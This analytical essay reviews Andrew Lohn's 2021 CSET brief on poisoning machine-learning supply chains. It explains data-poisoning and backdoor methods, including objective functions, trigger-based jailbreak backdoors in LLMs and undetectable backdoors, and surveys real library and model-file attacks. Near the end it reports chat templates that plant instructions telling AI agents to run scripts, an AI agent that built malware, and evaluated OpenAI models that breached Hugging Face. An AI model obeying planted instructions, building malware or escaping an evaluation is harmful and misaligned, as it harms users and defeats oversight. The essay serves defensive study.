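# "Poison in the Well": Andrew Lohn's argument about the shared resources of machine learning

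## What does the report argue, and on what evidence?

*Poison in the Well*, by Andrew Lohn, is a policy brief about the security of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, published it in June 2021. Lohn is a senior fellow in CSET's CyberAI Project. His speaker profile on the conference database InfoconDB lists earlier posts at the RAND Corporation, Sandia National Laboratories, NASA and Hewlett Packard Labs. He wrote the brief for American policymakers, mainly in defence, intelligence and Congress, and it ends with ten recommendations to the federal government.

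People who build machine learning systems usually use data, trained models and code that others have put online, and they rarely check them. Lohn compares these shared resources to a public well because anyone who corrupts them can affect everyone who uses them. He thinks the victims will find the corruption very hard to notice.

### What is in the well

The shared resources are datasets, pretrained models and libraries. A dataset is a collection of examples from which a model learns. ImageNet, the standard one for high-resolution pictures, holds over 14 million images that people have labelled by hand and sorted into more than 20,000 categories. A pretrained model is one that someone has already trained and offers for others to use or adapt. Adapting it usually means fine-tuning it, which is training it further on new data for a new task, at a small fraction of the original cost. A library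 is a package of ready-made code that other programs use, such as Google's TensorFlow or Facebook's PyTorch. The supply chain is everyone and everything that contributes a component to the finished system, including the sites that distribute the components.

Attackers can use these resources in two ways. They can change what a model learns, for instance by data poisoning, which means altering its training data. Often the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a sticker on a road sign. They can also put ordinary malicious code into a library or a model file. That code attacks the computer that runs it and may not change what the model has learned. Lohn calls both poison, but his evidence for malicious code is much stronger than his evidence for backdoors.

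Lohn works through the example of an imaginary application that handles language. Its developer starts from Hugging Face, a company that offers an open-source language library and distributes models and datasets made by others. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face when Lohn wrote. Hugging Face's code depends on TensorFlow and PyTorch, which have contributors of their own. Microsoft's GitHub hosts much of the code, Amazon distributes the pretrained models, and Facebook's CrowdTangle supplies data that students or company employees have found, filtered and cleaned. Lohn considers these organisations generally trustworthy, but he does not assume the same of everyone who works in them or sends them a contribution. He concludes that the developer cannot, in practice, find out who has shaped all the parts.

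### Earlier warnings

Researchers had described most of this before 2021. In 2017 Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg published *BadNets*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "machine learning model supply chain". They built a classifier for American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it.

Two years later, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), which listed eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of accidental failure. One entry describes an attacker who tampers with a popular model in a public collection, "thereby poisoning the well for anyone else", so the metaphor was in circulation too. The catalogue has separate entries for poisoned training data, backdoored models and ordinary software exploits, but Lohn's single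 metaphor blurs the distinctions between them.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also repeat a finding that they credit to *BadNets*. One model in a public collection did not match the hash its authors had given for it (a short digital fingerprint used to check that a file hasn't been changed), and 22 others had no hash. They take the mismatch as a sign of tampering, though an unrecorded update would also cause one. Lohn cites *BadNets* but leaves out this detail, which is unfortunate because it comes from a real collection rather than an experiment.

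In October 2020 the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published Sven Herpig's *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, with two CSET staff among the contributors. Herpig defines the supply chain more broadly than Lohn does, including specialised chips and the cloud services on which developers train models. He had already observed that an attack on a library or a pretrained model reaches every developer who later uses it, and that a backdoor can survive retraining. In December 2020 Lohn published *Hacking AI*, a primer on attacks against machine learning in general. It mentions in a single sentence that attackers might alter the public data developers build on.

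*Poison in the Well* expands that sentence into a full argument. Lohn adds mostly the history of attacks on conventional software, which he uses to persuade officials that the danger is more than academic.

### The premises and the evidence for them

Lohn does not number his steps, but they come down to four premises:

1. Developers of machine learning systems depend on a few shared resources.
2. Very many people are in a position to alter those resources.
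3. Corruption is hard to detect, and it passes to whatever developers build on the corrupted resource.
4. Capable states already attack ordinary software at its source.

Developers should therefore expect attacks on the sources of machine learning.

Lohn's most striking example of dependence on shared resources is Google Translate. He writes that in 2016 Google's engineers found that a neural network would let them replace 500,000 lines of code with 500 and translate more accurately. The new program is so short because it relies on TensorFlow, which has 2.5 million lines of code, and on large stores of data and weeks or years of computing time. Lohn takes the figures from a 2017 issue of Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*. The example shows how much unseen code a short program can depend on, but it is weaker evidence of trust in strangers than it looks, because TensorFlow is Google's own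 library.

He then offers download counts from PyPI, the main distribution site for libraries in the programming language Python, as they stood on 7 March 2021:

| Library | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 4,049,612 |
| SkLearn | 1,629,054 |
| Keras | 1,372,776 |
| PyTorch | 15,798 |
| PaddlePaddle | 4,283 |

The PyTorch figure cannot be right, because it would make PyTorch about 250 times less popular than the other library underlying Lohn's own example. The figure almost certainly counts downloads of the package named "pytorch", whereas PyPI distributes the library as "torch". PyPI's *pytorch* page shows that the package is a 689-byte placeholder with a note directing people to the real one. DepScope's *pytorch* entry says the placeholder was last updated in April 2019, so it was there when Lohn collected his numbers. The relative download counts also fit this explanation.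 pepy.tech's *pytorch* page shows 178,752 downloads of the placeholder in 30 days, while its *torch* page, in a count made after a release in May 2026, shows 87.2 million for the library.

The SkLearn row seems to have a milder version of the same fault. The library's proper name on PyPI is "scikit-learn", and according to PyPI's *sklearn* page, "sklearn" had about a fifth as many downloads in October 2022. If the ratio was similar in March 2021, scikit-learn had about eight million downloads a month, twice as many as TensorFlow.

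So the table can't be used to rank the libraries, and its PyTorch row does not measure PyTorch. But both errors make developers' dependence look smaller than it was, so correcting them strengthens Lohn's first premise. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls counts like those in every row "highly inaccurate", partly because a computer that has kept an earlier copy does not download again, which lowers the count. Automated testing raises it. Lohn wants only a "rough sense" of scale, and the counts are accurate enough for that. The scale has since grown. An undated count in PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to torch* puts TensorFlow at 16.4 million downloads a month.

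The mistaken row is good evidence of a different risk, typosquatting, in which an attacker gives a malicious package nearly the same name as a popular one and waits for people to get the name wrong. People or automated scripts requested PyTorch from PyPI under the wrong name nearly 16,000 times in a month. If an attacker had held that name, each request would have fetched the attacker's code. The maintainers of scikit-learn keep the name "sklearn" so that nobody malicious can take it.

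Lohn counts at least 40 cases of typosquatting on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, one of them with over half a million downloads. In 2016 an undergraduate used typosquatting to get into 23 US government accounts and two military ones. Some of these episodes were probably experiments rather than crimes, judging by the articles Lohn cites (one is titled "Python Typosquatting for Fun not Profit"), but they still show that the method works.

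Typosquatting needs no access to the genuine library. Two other cases, which are the main evidence for the second premise, show how attackers get that access. In 2018 someone stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a library that helps to secure connections between computers, and edited the code so that it sent out users' secret keys. In the other case, the volunteer who maintained event-stream, a library with two million downloads a week, had grown tired of the work and handed it to another volunteer. The new maintainer promptly added code that stole users' login details in order to take their Bitcoin, but only once the library had been included in a particular Bitcoin wallet, CoPay.

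Lohn uses Heartbleed to show how far a single flaw can spread. It was an accidental programming error in OpenSSL, a free encryption tool that a handful of volunteers built and maintained. Steve Marquess, president of the OpenSSL Foundation, said the real mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often". When its discoverers announced the flaw in April 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable, and attackers could exploit it with a one-line command.

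A deliberate change can stay hidden just as long. Intruders at Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls and other network equipment, hid a password in the company's code by making it resemble the debugging text that programmers leave in code, and it went unnoticed for two years. They also changed how the software generated one of its random numbers, which let them decrypt customers' traffic. Every customer who installed the product got both changes.

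The Juniper operation also supports the fourth premise, because Lohn reports that it was Chinese. He also cites Chinese attacks on network management software, a computer clean-up tool and video games. His Russian examples are the SolarWinds operation, which gave hackers access to many American companies and government agencies, and NotPetya, malware that spread through the software supply chain and caused more costly damage than any earlier cyber attack.

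### From ordinary software to trained models

This history carries over almost completely to machine learning libraries. TensorFlow is software that people install in the same way as any other Python package, so whatever worked on event-stream should work on a machine learning library.

Lohn names no case in which an attacker outside a laboratory poisoned a public dataset or planted a backdoor in a shared pretrained model. His examples are all researchers' demonstrations: eyeglasses that fool facial recognition, pictures of frogs with tiny alterations, and letter combinations that reverse a model's classification of a review. They show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone with hostile aims would bother with them. An attacker who can already run code on the victim's machine has less need of a backdoor in the model. The executive summary calls the risk "not hypothetical", but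 that phrase refers to software flaws in the tools rather than to poisoned datasets or models.

The fourth premise contains a smaller stretch. Lohn writes that nation-states have used all the techniques he describes, but the state operations he names went through companies' products. He ties no government to typosquatting or to the hijacking of an open-source library, and machine learning's shared resources are mostly open. A state that can break into Juniper can presumably take over a tired volunteer's project with less effort, so Lohn's claim is reasonable, but it is an inference.

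Lohn does not address the objection that a spy would not want to poison a resource everyone uses, but his own cases offer a fair answer to it. Herpig expects attacks on pretrained models and brokered datasets to be mostly untargeted, because the attacker cannot choose who will use them. The attacker would therefore spend effort, and risk discovery, on thousands of systems of no interest. But the event-stream code spread to everyone and acted only inside CoPay, and a backdoor's trigger can likewise leave a model harmless to nearly all its users.

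A corrupted component doesn't necessarily bring down the system around it. Lohn illustrates this well in *Hacking AI* with a car whose vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit. The car may still stop if its laser or radar picks up crossing traffic, or if its instructions forbid it to cross a blind junction at speed. *Poison in the Well*, the later brief, says little about such safeguards, which makes it easy to mistake an affected system for a compromised one.

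Lohn's strongest claim in the brief is that poison in the well "seems inevitable". A few pages later he concedes that it is "difficult to know exactly how serious the security risks are". The two statements are compatible, because the first concerns whether an attack will happen somewhere and the second how much harm it will do. The case for inevitability rests on the number of links in the supply chain. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of a thousand contributors independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being malicious or of losing an account to someone who is. The chance of at least one bad contributor is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and with five thousand contributors it passes 99 per cent. The calculation leaves out whether a reviewer would catch the bad contribution, whether it would end up in anything important, and what it would do there.

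Evidence on those points was slow to arrive. After a later CSET workshop on threats to AI, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin reported in *Why your current cybersecurity policies won't cover you for AI* that most knowledge of AI's vulnerabilities still came from laboratory tests.

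## How can a dataset, a model or a library be poisoned?

Those laboratory tests cover datasets, pretrained models and libraries. Their results vary greatly with how the developer trains the model, and Lohn's short summaries omit most of that variation.

### Datasets

The simplest way to poison a dataset is to change its labels. Lohn imagines a data collector who works for a foreign intelligence agency and relabels a picture of a fighter jet as a passenger jet. A computer trained on that data will tend to make the same mistake. He thinks the trick may be too easy to detect, and anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong.

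Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to poison a dataset while leaving every label correct. Their attack makes a model misclassify one particular picture. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photograph of a plane as a frog. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog and alters it so that a person still sees a frog but the model represents it much like the plane. Whoever labels the altered picture will write "frog". The attacker needs no access to the dataset and could put the picture online, where a program that gathers training images might find it.

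The altered picture p is the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base, and f(x) is the set of numbers the network's next-to-last layer produces for x, which the last layer uses to choose a label. The first term is small when the network represents x much as it represents the plane. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the original frog, and β sets how much that matters. When the developer trains on p with the label "frog", the last layer has to shift its boundary between planes and frogs to put p on the frog side. The target is very close to p in the next-to-last layer, so it tends to cross over too. This is not strictly a backdoor, because there is no trigger and the attacker never alters the target.

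If the developer keeps a pretrained network fixed and retrains only its last layer, one poisoned image can be enough to compromise the model. Shafahi and colleagues tried this 1,099 times on a model that told dogs from fish, and it worked every time. The model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent on average. They point out that the conditions were unusually favourable to the attack because the layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it was certain to fit every image, including the poisoned one.

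Fine-tuning all the layers made the attack much harder. The earlier layers adjusted until the network represented the poisoned frog as a frog again, while its representation of the target stayed the same. Shafahi and colleagues then used 50 poisoned images, each with a copy of the target blended in at up to 30 per cent opacity. This made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60 per cent of the time and a randomly chosen plane as a frog 53 per cent of the time. The frogs in Lohn's phrase "tiny changes to pictures of frogs" come from this harder experiment, where the changes were larger than he suggests. The network still started from pretrained weights, so the 60 per cent is a result for fine-tuning, not for training from scratch.

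Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, re-created the 50-image attack and then changed the conditions. They also ran it on a standard benchmark that allowed only small alterations to each image:

| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original conditions, re-created | 92% |
| Developer randomly flips and crops the training images | 51% |
| Target appears as its mirror image | 7% |
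| Benchmark: last layer retrained for a new task, attacker has the developer's pretrained model | 22% |
| Benchmark: the same, but attacker has a different model | 7% |
| Benchmark: model trained from scratch | 1.33% |

Developers routinely use random flips and crops when training image classifiers, so an ordinary developer would have weakened the attack without knowing about it. The mirror-image result is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a real plane never looks exactly the same twice. Some of the changes to the pictures were also easy to see, and one cat had become unrecognisable.

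Other attacks did better. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first use of correctly labelled data to poison deep networks trained from scratch. In a benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, a later method, Witches' Brew, used 500 poisoned images and succeeded 26 per cent of the time against networks trained from scratch. They concluded that many published attacks were not a practical threat but that some recent ones were cause for concern. Lohn wrote a year later, and his account of the frogs would have been more accurate if it had included some of these findings.

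The evidence from language models is more worrying. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each made of a short piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random word fragments. A hundred documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

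Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger dataset helps the attacker because it offers more places to insert them.

This backdoor made the models produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. It would annoy users, but it did not steal anything or give the attacker control. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it before any fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and it slowly faded as they continued training on clean text. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the model Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers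 raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, which turn a raw model into a safe and helpful assistant. The figure of 250 documents is therefore the number needed to plant a simple backdoor in a raw model, and it does not establish how many would corrupt a finished chatbot. Applying it to models much larger than 13 billion parameters is also an extrapolation, though the trend gives no reason to expect that size alone will protect larger models.

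### Pretrained models

An attacker who trains the model has far more control than one who can only add examples to its data. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to a street-sign classifier's training set and labelled them as speed limits. They tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The resulting models classified between 90 and 94 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. On ordinary signs, their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of an unpoisoned model's 90 per cent, so a developer who tested them on clean pictures would have had little reason to suspect them. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near the researchers' office with a Post-it note stuck to it.

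They then acted as a developer who downloads such a model and adapts it to Swedish signs. They retrained the final layers on clean Swedish pictures and left the earlier layers alone, a common practice at the time. The adapted model was right on 74.9 per cent of clean signs but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker. A model adapted from one without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent. So the backdoor survived in a weaker form that made errors more frequent. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it by amplifying the neurons that responded to the sticker. Amplifying them twentyfold cut accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1 per cent, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent, which a careful developer might notice.

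Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied a harder case, in which the developer fine-tunes every layer. They worked with BERT, a language model that developers commonly adapted to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They wanted the adapted model to classify any review as positive if it contained a rare letter combination such as "cf" or "bb". Fine-tuning might overwrite this backdoor, and they dealt with that problem in two ways.

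One was to train the poisoned model to minimise

L_P + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where L_P measures how badly the backdoor works and L_FT how badly the model does the developer's task. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which each quantity rises fastest. If the two directions conflict, fine-tuning will damage the backdoor, and the second term then adds a penalty whose size λ controls. The training therefore favours weights at which the developer's later work will do the backdoor no harm. The other method was to replace the model's internal representation of "cf" with an average of its representations of ten positive words, such as "great". Because "cf" hardly ever appears in the developer's data, fine-tuning barely changes it.

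After fine-tuning, the trigger made the model classify 100 per cent of negative reviews as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for a clean model. The attack worked equally well when Kurita and colleagues prepared it using different reviews from the developer's. It also worked with company names as triggers, so a firm could in principle release a model that classifies any review mentioning the firm as positive.

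The attack worked less well on a spam filter, where the best version that kept the filter accurate let through 58 per cent of spam, even with 30 trigger words in each email. When the developer fine-tuned on film reviews with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which make the adjustments larger and more erratic, the attack's success rate fell to between 50 and 63 per cent, and the model lost about two points of accuracy. Lohn is right that a poisoned model can keep its backdoor through retraining, but how much of it remains depends partly on settings the attacker does not choose.

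Attackers can also choose where in the network to put the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in the higher layers but not those in the first layers. The paper's attack uses combinations of words as triggers, which are harder to find than a single odd word.

### Libraries

Libraries mostly expose their users to malicious code, but they also download datasets and models, and may deliver poisoned ones if they don't check the files. The standard check is to compare the hash of the downloaded file with the one its publisher gives. Lohn found that machine learning libraries generally skipped this step. Practice seems to have improved since then. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, write that checks on model weights are now routine, though the templates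 and settings files that come with a model get much less protection.

Libraries that did check often used MD5, a hashing method that researchers had broken some 15 years earlier by finding ways to make two different files with the same hash. An attacker could publish a clean model, wait for people to inspect it, and later substitute a poisoned one that passes the same check. Lohn adds that a third party could make the switch while the file is travelling across the network. That would work only if the third party had also prepared the clean file, because the flaws in MD5 made it easy to create a matching pair but still impractical to match a file that someone else had already published. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long, so creating a matching pair by brute force takes about 2^64 attempts, while matching an already published file takes about 2^128.

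MD5 therefore fails mainly against a dishonest publisher, and no hash helps much in that case. Kurita and colleagues note that a hash check is only as trustworthy as the source that distributes the weights. If a site uses no encryption, an interceptor has an easier option, which is to replace both the file and any hash listed beside it in transit. Lohn's example is the site that hosted a popular collection of handwritten digits.

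Lohn's most alarming example of a flaw in the code itself concerns NumPy, a numerical library on which TensorFlow and most of its rivals depend. In 2019 researchers reported a flaw, rated 9.8 out of ten for severity, that let attackers run any code they liked on a victim's computer. NumPy could load files in a Python format called pickle, which can hold instructions as well as data. The rating overstates the danger, because the attacker had to get the victim to open a malicious file. Third parties dispute the flaw, according to its public entry, CVE-2019-6446, because loading pickle files from a trusted source can be legitimate. NumPy's developers still switched the feature off by default. Although nobody introduced the flaw to do harm, Lohn calls it "a significant poison in a major well".

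Image resizing creates a weakness that is more specific to machine learning. Inception, a well-known image classifier, accepts only pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so a library has to shrink anything larger. If a picture is 1,196 by 1,196 pixels, the crudest method keeps one pixel from each block of 16 and discards the rest, so the model sees only 89,401 of the 1,430,416 pixels, or 6.25 per cent. An attacker who overwrites just those pixels can show the model a different picture, while a person looking at the full-sized version sees the original with a little speckling.

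Xiao and colleagues first described this attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017). In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), Lohn applied it to bilinear resizing, a common default that blends four source pixels into each new one. With bilinear resizing, the attacker in the example above would have to alter 25 per cent of the picture. The share is smaller for larger pictures. Lohn hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth measuring 3,744 by 6,660 pixels by altering only about 1.4 per cent of it.

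He then tested 1,000 pairs of pictures. Inception identified the hidden picture 86.6 per cent of the time and the visible one 0.2 per cent. VGG16, a classifier that uses a different input size, never identified the hidden picture, although its accuracy on the visible one fell by half. The defence is antialiasing, which blends many neighbouring pixels into each new one. With it switched on, Inception recognised the visible picture 82.1 per cent of the time and the hidden one no more often than chance. Antialiasing reduced accuracy on clean pictures by about two points and could be far slower on large ones. TensorFlow left it off by default.

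In Lohn's version, the attacker tampers with the picture the model has to classify, so neither the model nor the library is poisoned. But *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the same trick can hide poisoned training images, because the alterations become visible only after resizing. This would help attackers avoid the unsightly pictures that Schwarzschild and colleagues complained about, at least where people check the images at full size.

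### Finding a backdoor

Testing a model on clean data does not reveal a good backdoor, so defenders have to search for the trigger. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded how often each one changed the model's answer. In the review classifier, the trigger words stood out because they were rare and had a very large effect. They were harder to pick out in the spam filter, where the attack was weaker. Testing words one at a time may well miss a trigger made of several words.

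There are also backdoors that no efficient test can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for a case where a bank pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to make the model accept any application after a very slight change.

They gave two kinds of proof. One applies to any model and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model's behaviour changes only when the input contains a valid signature, so the bank could test it indefinitely without finding such an input. This proof assumes the bank can submit applications and see the answers but cannot examine the model's workings.

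With the other kind, the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The company hides the backdoor in the supposedly random numbers from which training starts, and detecting it would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. But this proof covers only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Today's language models have many layers and learn the weights in all of them, so the proof doesn't show whether a company could hide a backdoor in them equally well.

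In both cases the attacker controls the training. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could produce a backdoor undetectable to someone who can inspect the model, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related result. A backdoored model has a hidden rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. If the attacker can install that rule only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to recover this way, the attacker could not have installed it either. Kaneko also ran experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective for the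 attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

The result does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Kurita and colleagues did when they replaced the representation of "cf", or one who optimises images as in the poison frogs attack. It also assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. Existing search methods can find usable examples for moderately complex rules, at least for the one family of rules that Kaneko tested. Otherwise, examples come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from the investigation of an attack that has already happened, and a developer who has just downloaded a model is unlikely to have examples from either source.

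## Have such attacks happened since?

Attackers have corrupted machine learning libraries several times since Lohn's paper appeared, and have also put malicious model files online. The well-documented cases all involve malicious code, or harmful instructions packaged with a model whose weights are unchanged.

### Libraries

An early case came in December 2022, when someone put a malicious package called "torchtriton" on PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions its developers release daily, needed a package with exactly that name, which the developers kept on their own server. Python's installer took the copy from PyPI instead. For about five days, people who installed a nightly build on Linux could also get code that sent out files from their computers, including the secret keys they used to log in elsewhere. The malicious package had about 2,300 downloads. PyTorch's ordinary releases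 were safe. A person who claimed responsibility said it had been security research.

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 was far bigger. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface, and people install it 15 to 20 million times a week. A criminal group called TeamPCP reached it through Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack* explains that LiteLLM's build process fetched the newest version of Trivy every time it ran, without checking a hash. TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, which the build process then installed for its security scan.

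That exposed the credential with which LiteLLM published its releases on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used it to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who checked could have seen that the new releases had no counterpart there. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code looked for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets stored on the computer. The code encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

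The attackers made a mistake that exposed the attack. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so the copies multiplied until the computer crashed. This happened to a machine at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, according to its report *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Nobody there had asked for the new version; a plugin for the code editor Cursor had brought it in as one of its components.

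Sources disagree about how long the releases were available. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives the most widely repeated count of downloads, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* and PyPI's *Incident Report* both describe a much longer attack:

| Source | Time on PyPI | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
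| Sonatype | at least 2 hours | not given |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI withdrew the releases itself and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload. If either of the shorter times were right, PyPI would have withdrawn the releases more than half an hour before anyone complained. The download counts are compatible, since FutureSearch's averages about 1,000 a minute and PyPI's about 780. FutureSearch probably counted downloads from roughly the first third of the attack.

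Neither count gives the number of victims, because automated systems account for many of the downloads. FutureSearch also found that 2,337 packages on PyPI depend on LiteLLM, and that 2,054 of them (88 per cent) set no version limit that would have kept the malicious releases out. That figure may overstate the exposure, because a developer can fix the version of every component in an application even when the packages inside it are more permissive. PyPI compared the malicious downloads with LiteLLM's normal traffic and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took the newest version. That share is still very high, but it is a better guide to how many users were unprotected.

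Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, describes how TeamPCP extorted its victims for money and used each theft to prepare the next. The group stole credentials from the developers of one tool and used them to publish a malicious version of another, as with Trivy and LiteLLM.

In August 2026 Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, alleging that they were "principal participants". Investigators estimate that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The European Commission and GitHub were among the victims. The security company CloudSEK estimates that the LiteLLM attack alone potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations, though many of those may have lost nothing (Willing, 2026,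 *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*).

In May 2026 another attack put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages online. One of the Python packages was the official library of the French AI company Mistral, according to LiteLLM, which assured its users that they were not affected.

LiteLLM was compromised again in October, although it had rebuilt its release process after the March attack. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the compromise to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key, and in October an attacker used it to obtain credentials that gave full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. A special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's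 office, normally had to approve each release. That week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish one, and the attacker could meet that requirement with credentials stolen from two engineers.

This attack was harder for users to guard against than the one in March, because LiteLLM's official system built and signed the malicious release. Checking the signature would not have revealed the problem. The release stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could reach. Wang found a similar interest in AI model credentials inside LiteLLM's own systems. The attacker seems to have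 wanted to use other people's models, and there is no sign of an attempt to change them.

### Models

The malicious models found so far have had far fewer downloads. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five were in GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes them to two attackers.

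A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Both attackers used the template to add instructions that the user never saw. One of them, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, also hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of two model files, in a part that the software loading the model does not read. Mir2k later changed the templates so that the models would prompt users to run a command that started the hidden program. When a certain phrase appeared, the other attacker's template added instructions for any AI agent using the model to download and run a script.

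The second attack looks very much like a backdoor, but nobody trained the behaviour into the model, and replacing the template removes it completely. The attack supports Arif and colleagues' observation that templates get much less protection than weights.

The number of people harmed is probably well below 2,428. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün points out. Also, Mir2k did not change the templates until 26 November, the day before Düzgün took the download figures. Anyone who downloaded one of those two models before then, and did not download it again, had the hidden program but not the instruction that would have started it.

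Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this doesn't measure how common poisoned models are. Düzgün's tool checks for suspicious templates and for data hidden in the file. A backdoor like those in *BadNets* is in the weights, so the tool would miss it. Most of the repositories also have very few users, so the share that are malicious is a poor guide to the risk of any particular download.

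The scan also missed anything that Hugging Face had already removed. Two days earlier, JFrog had found an account that published a fake Llama model containing a program that stole credentials from the computer that loaded it (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026). An AI agent had built the model for a person whom JFrog could not identify. The agent tested the program on its own machine, so its own secrets leaked first. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. Only two of them held finished attacks, and JFrog knew of no victims. Düzgün's total excludes these repositories because they were gone by 26 November.

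### Datasets and the sites that host them

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, getting in through an uploaded dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intruders were models that OpenAI was evaluating, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's account of how they got in differs from Hugging Face's. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered any public model or dataset.

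The best-known claim that a state has tried to poison training data concerns Russia's Pravda network. This group of about 150 websites republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages, but has few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network produced at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suggested that the sites were meant for the programs that collect text for language models, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

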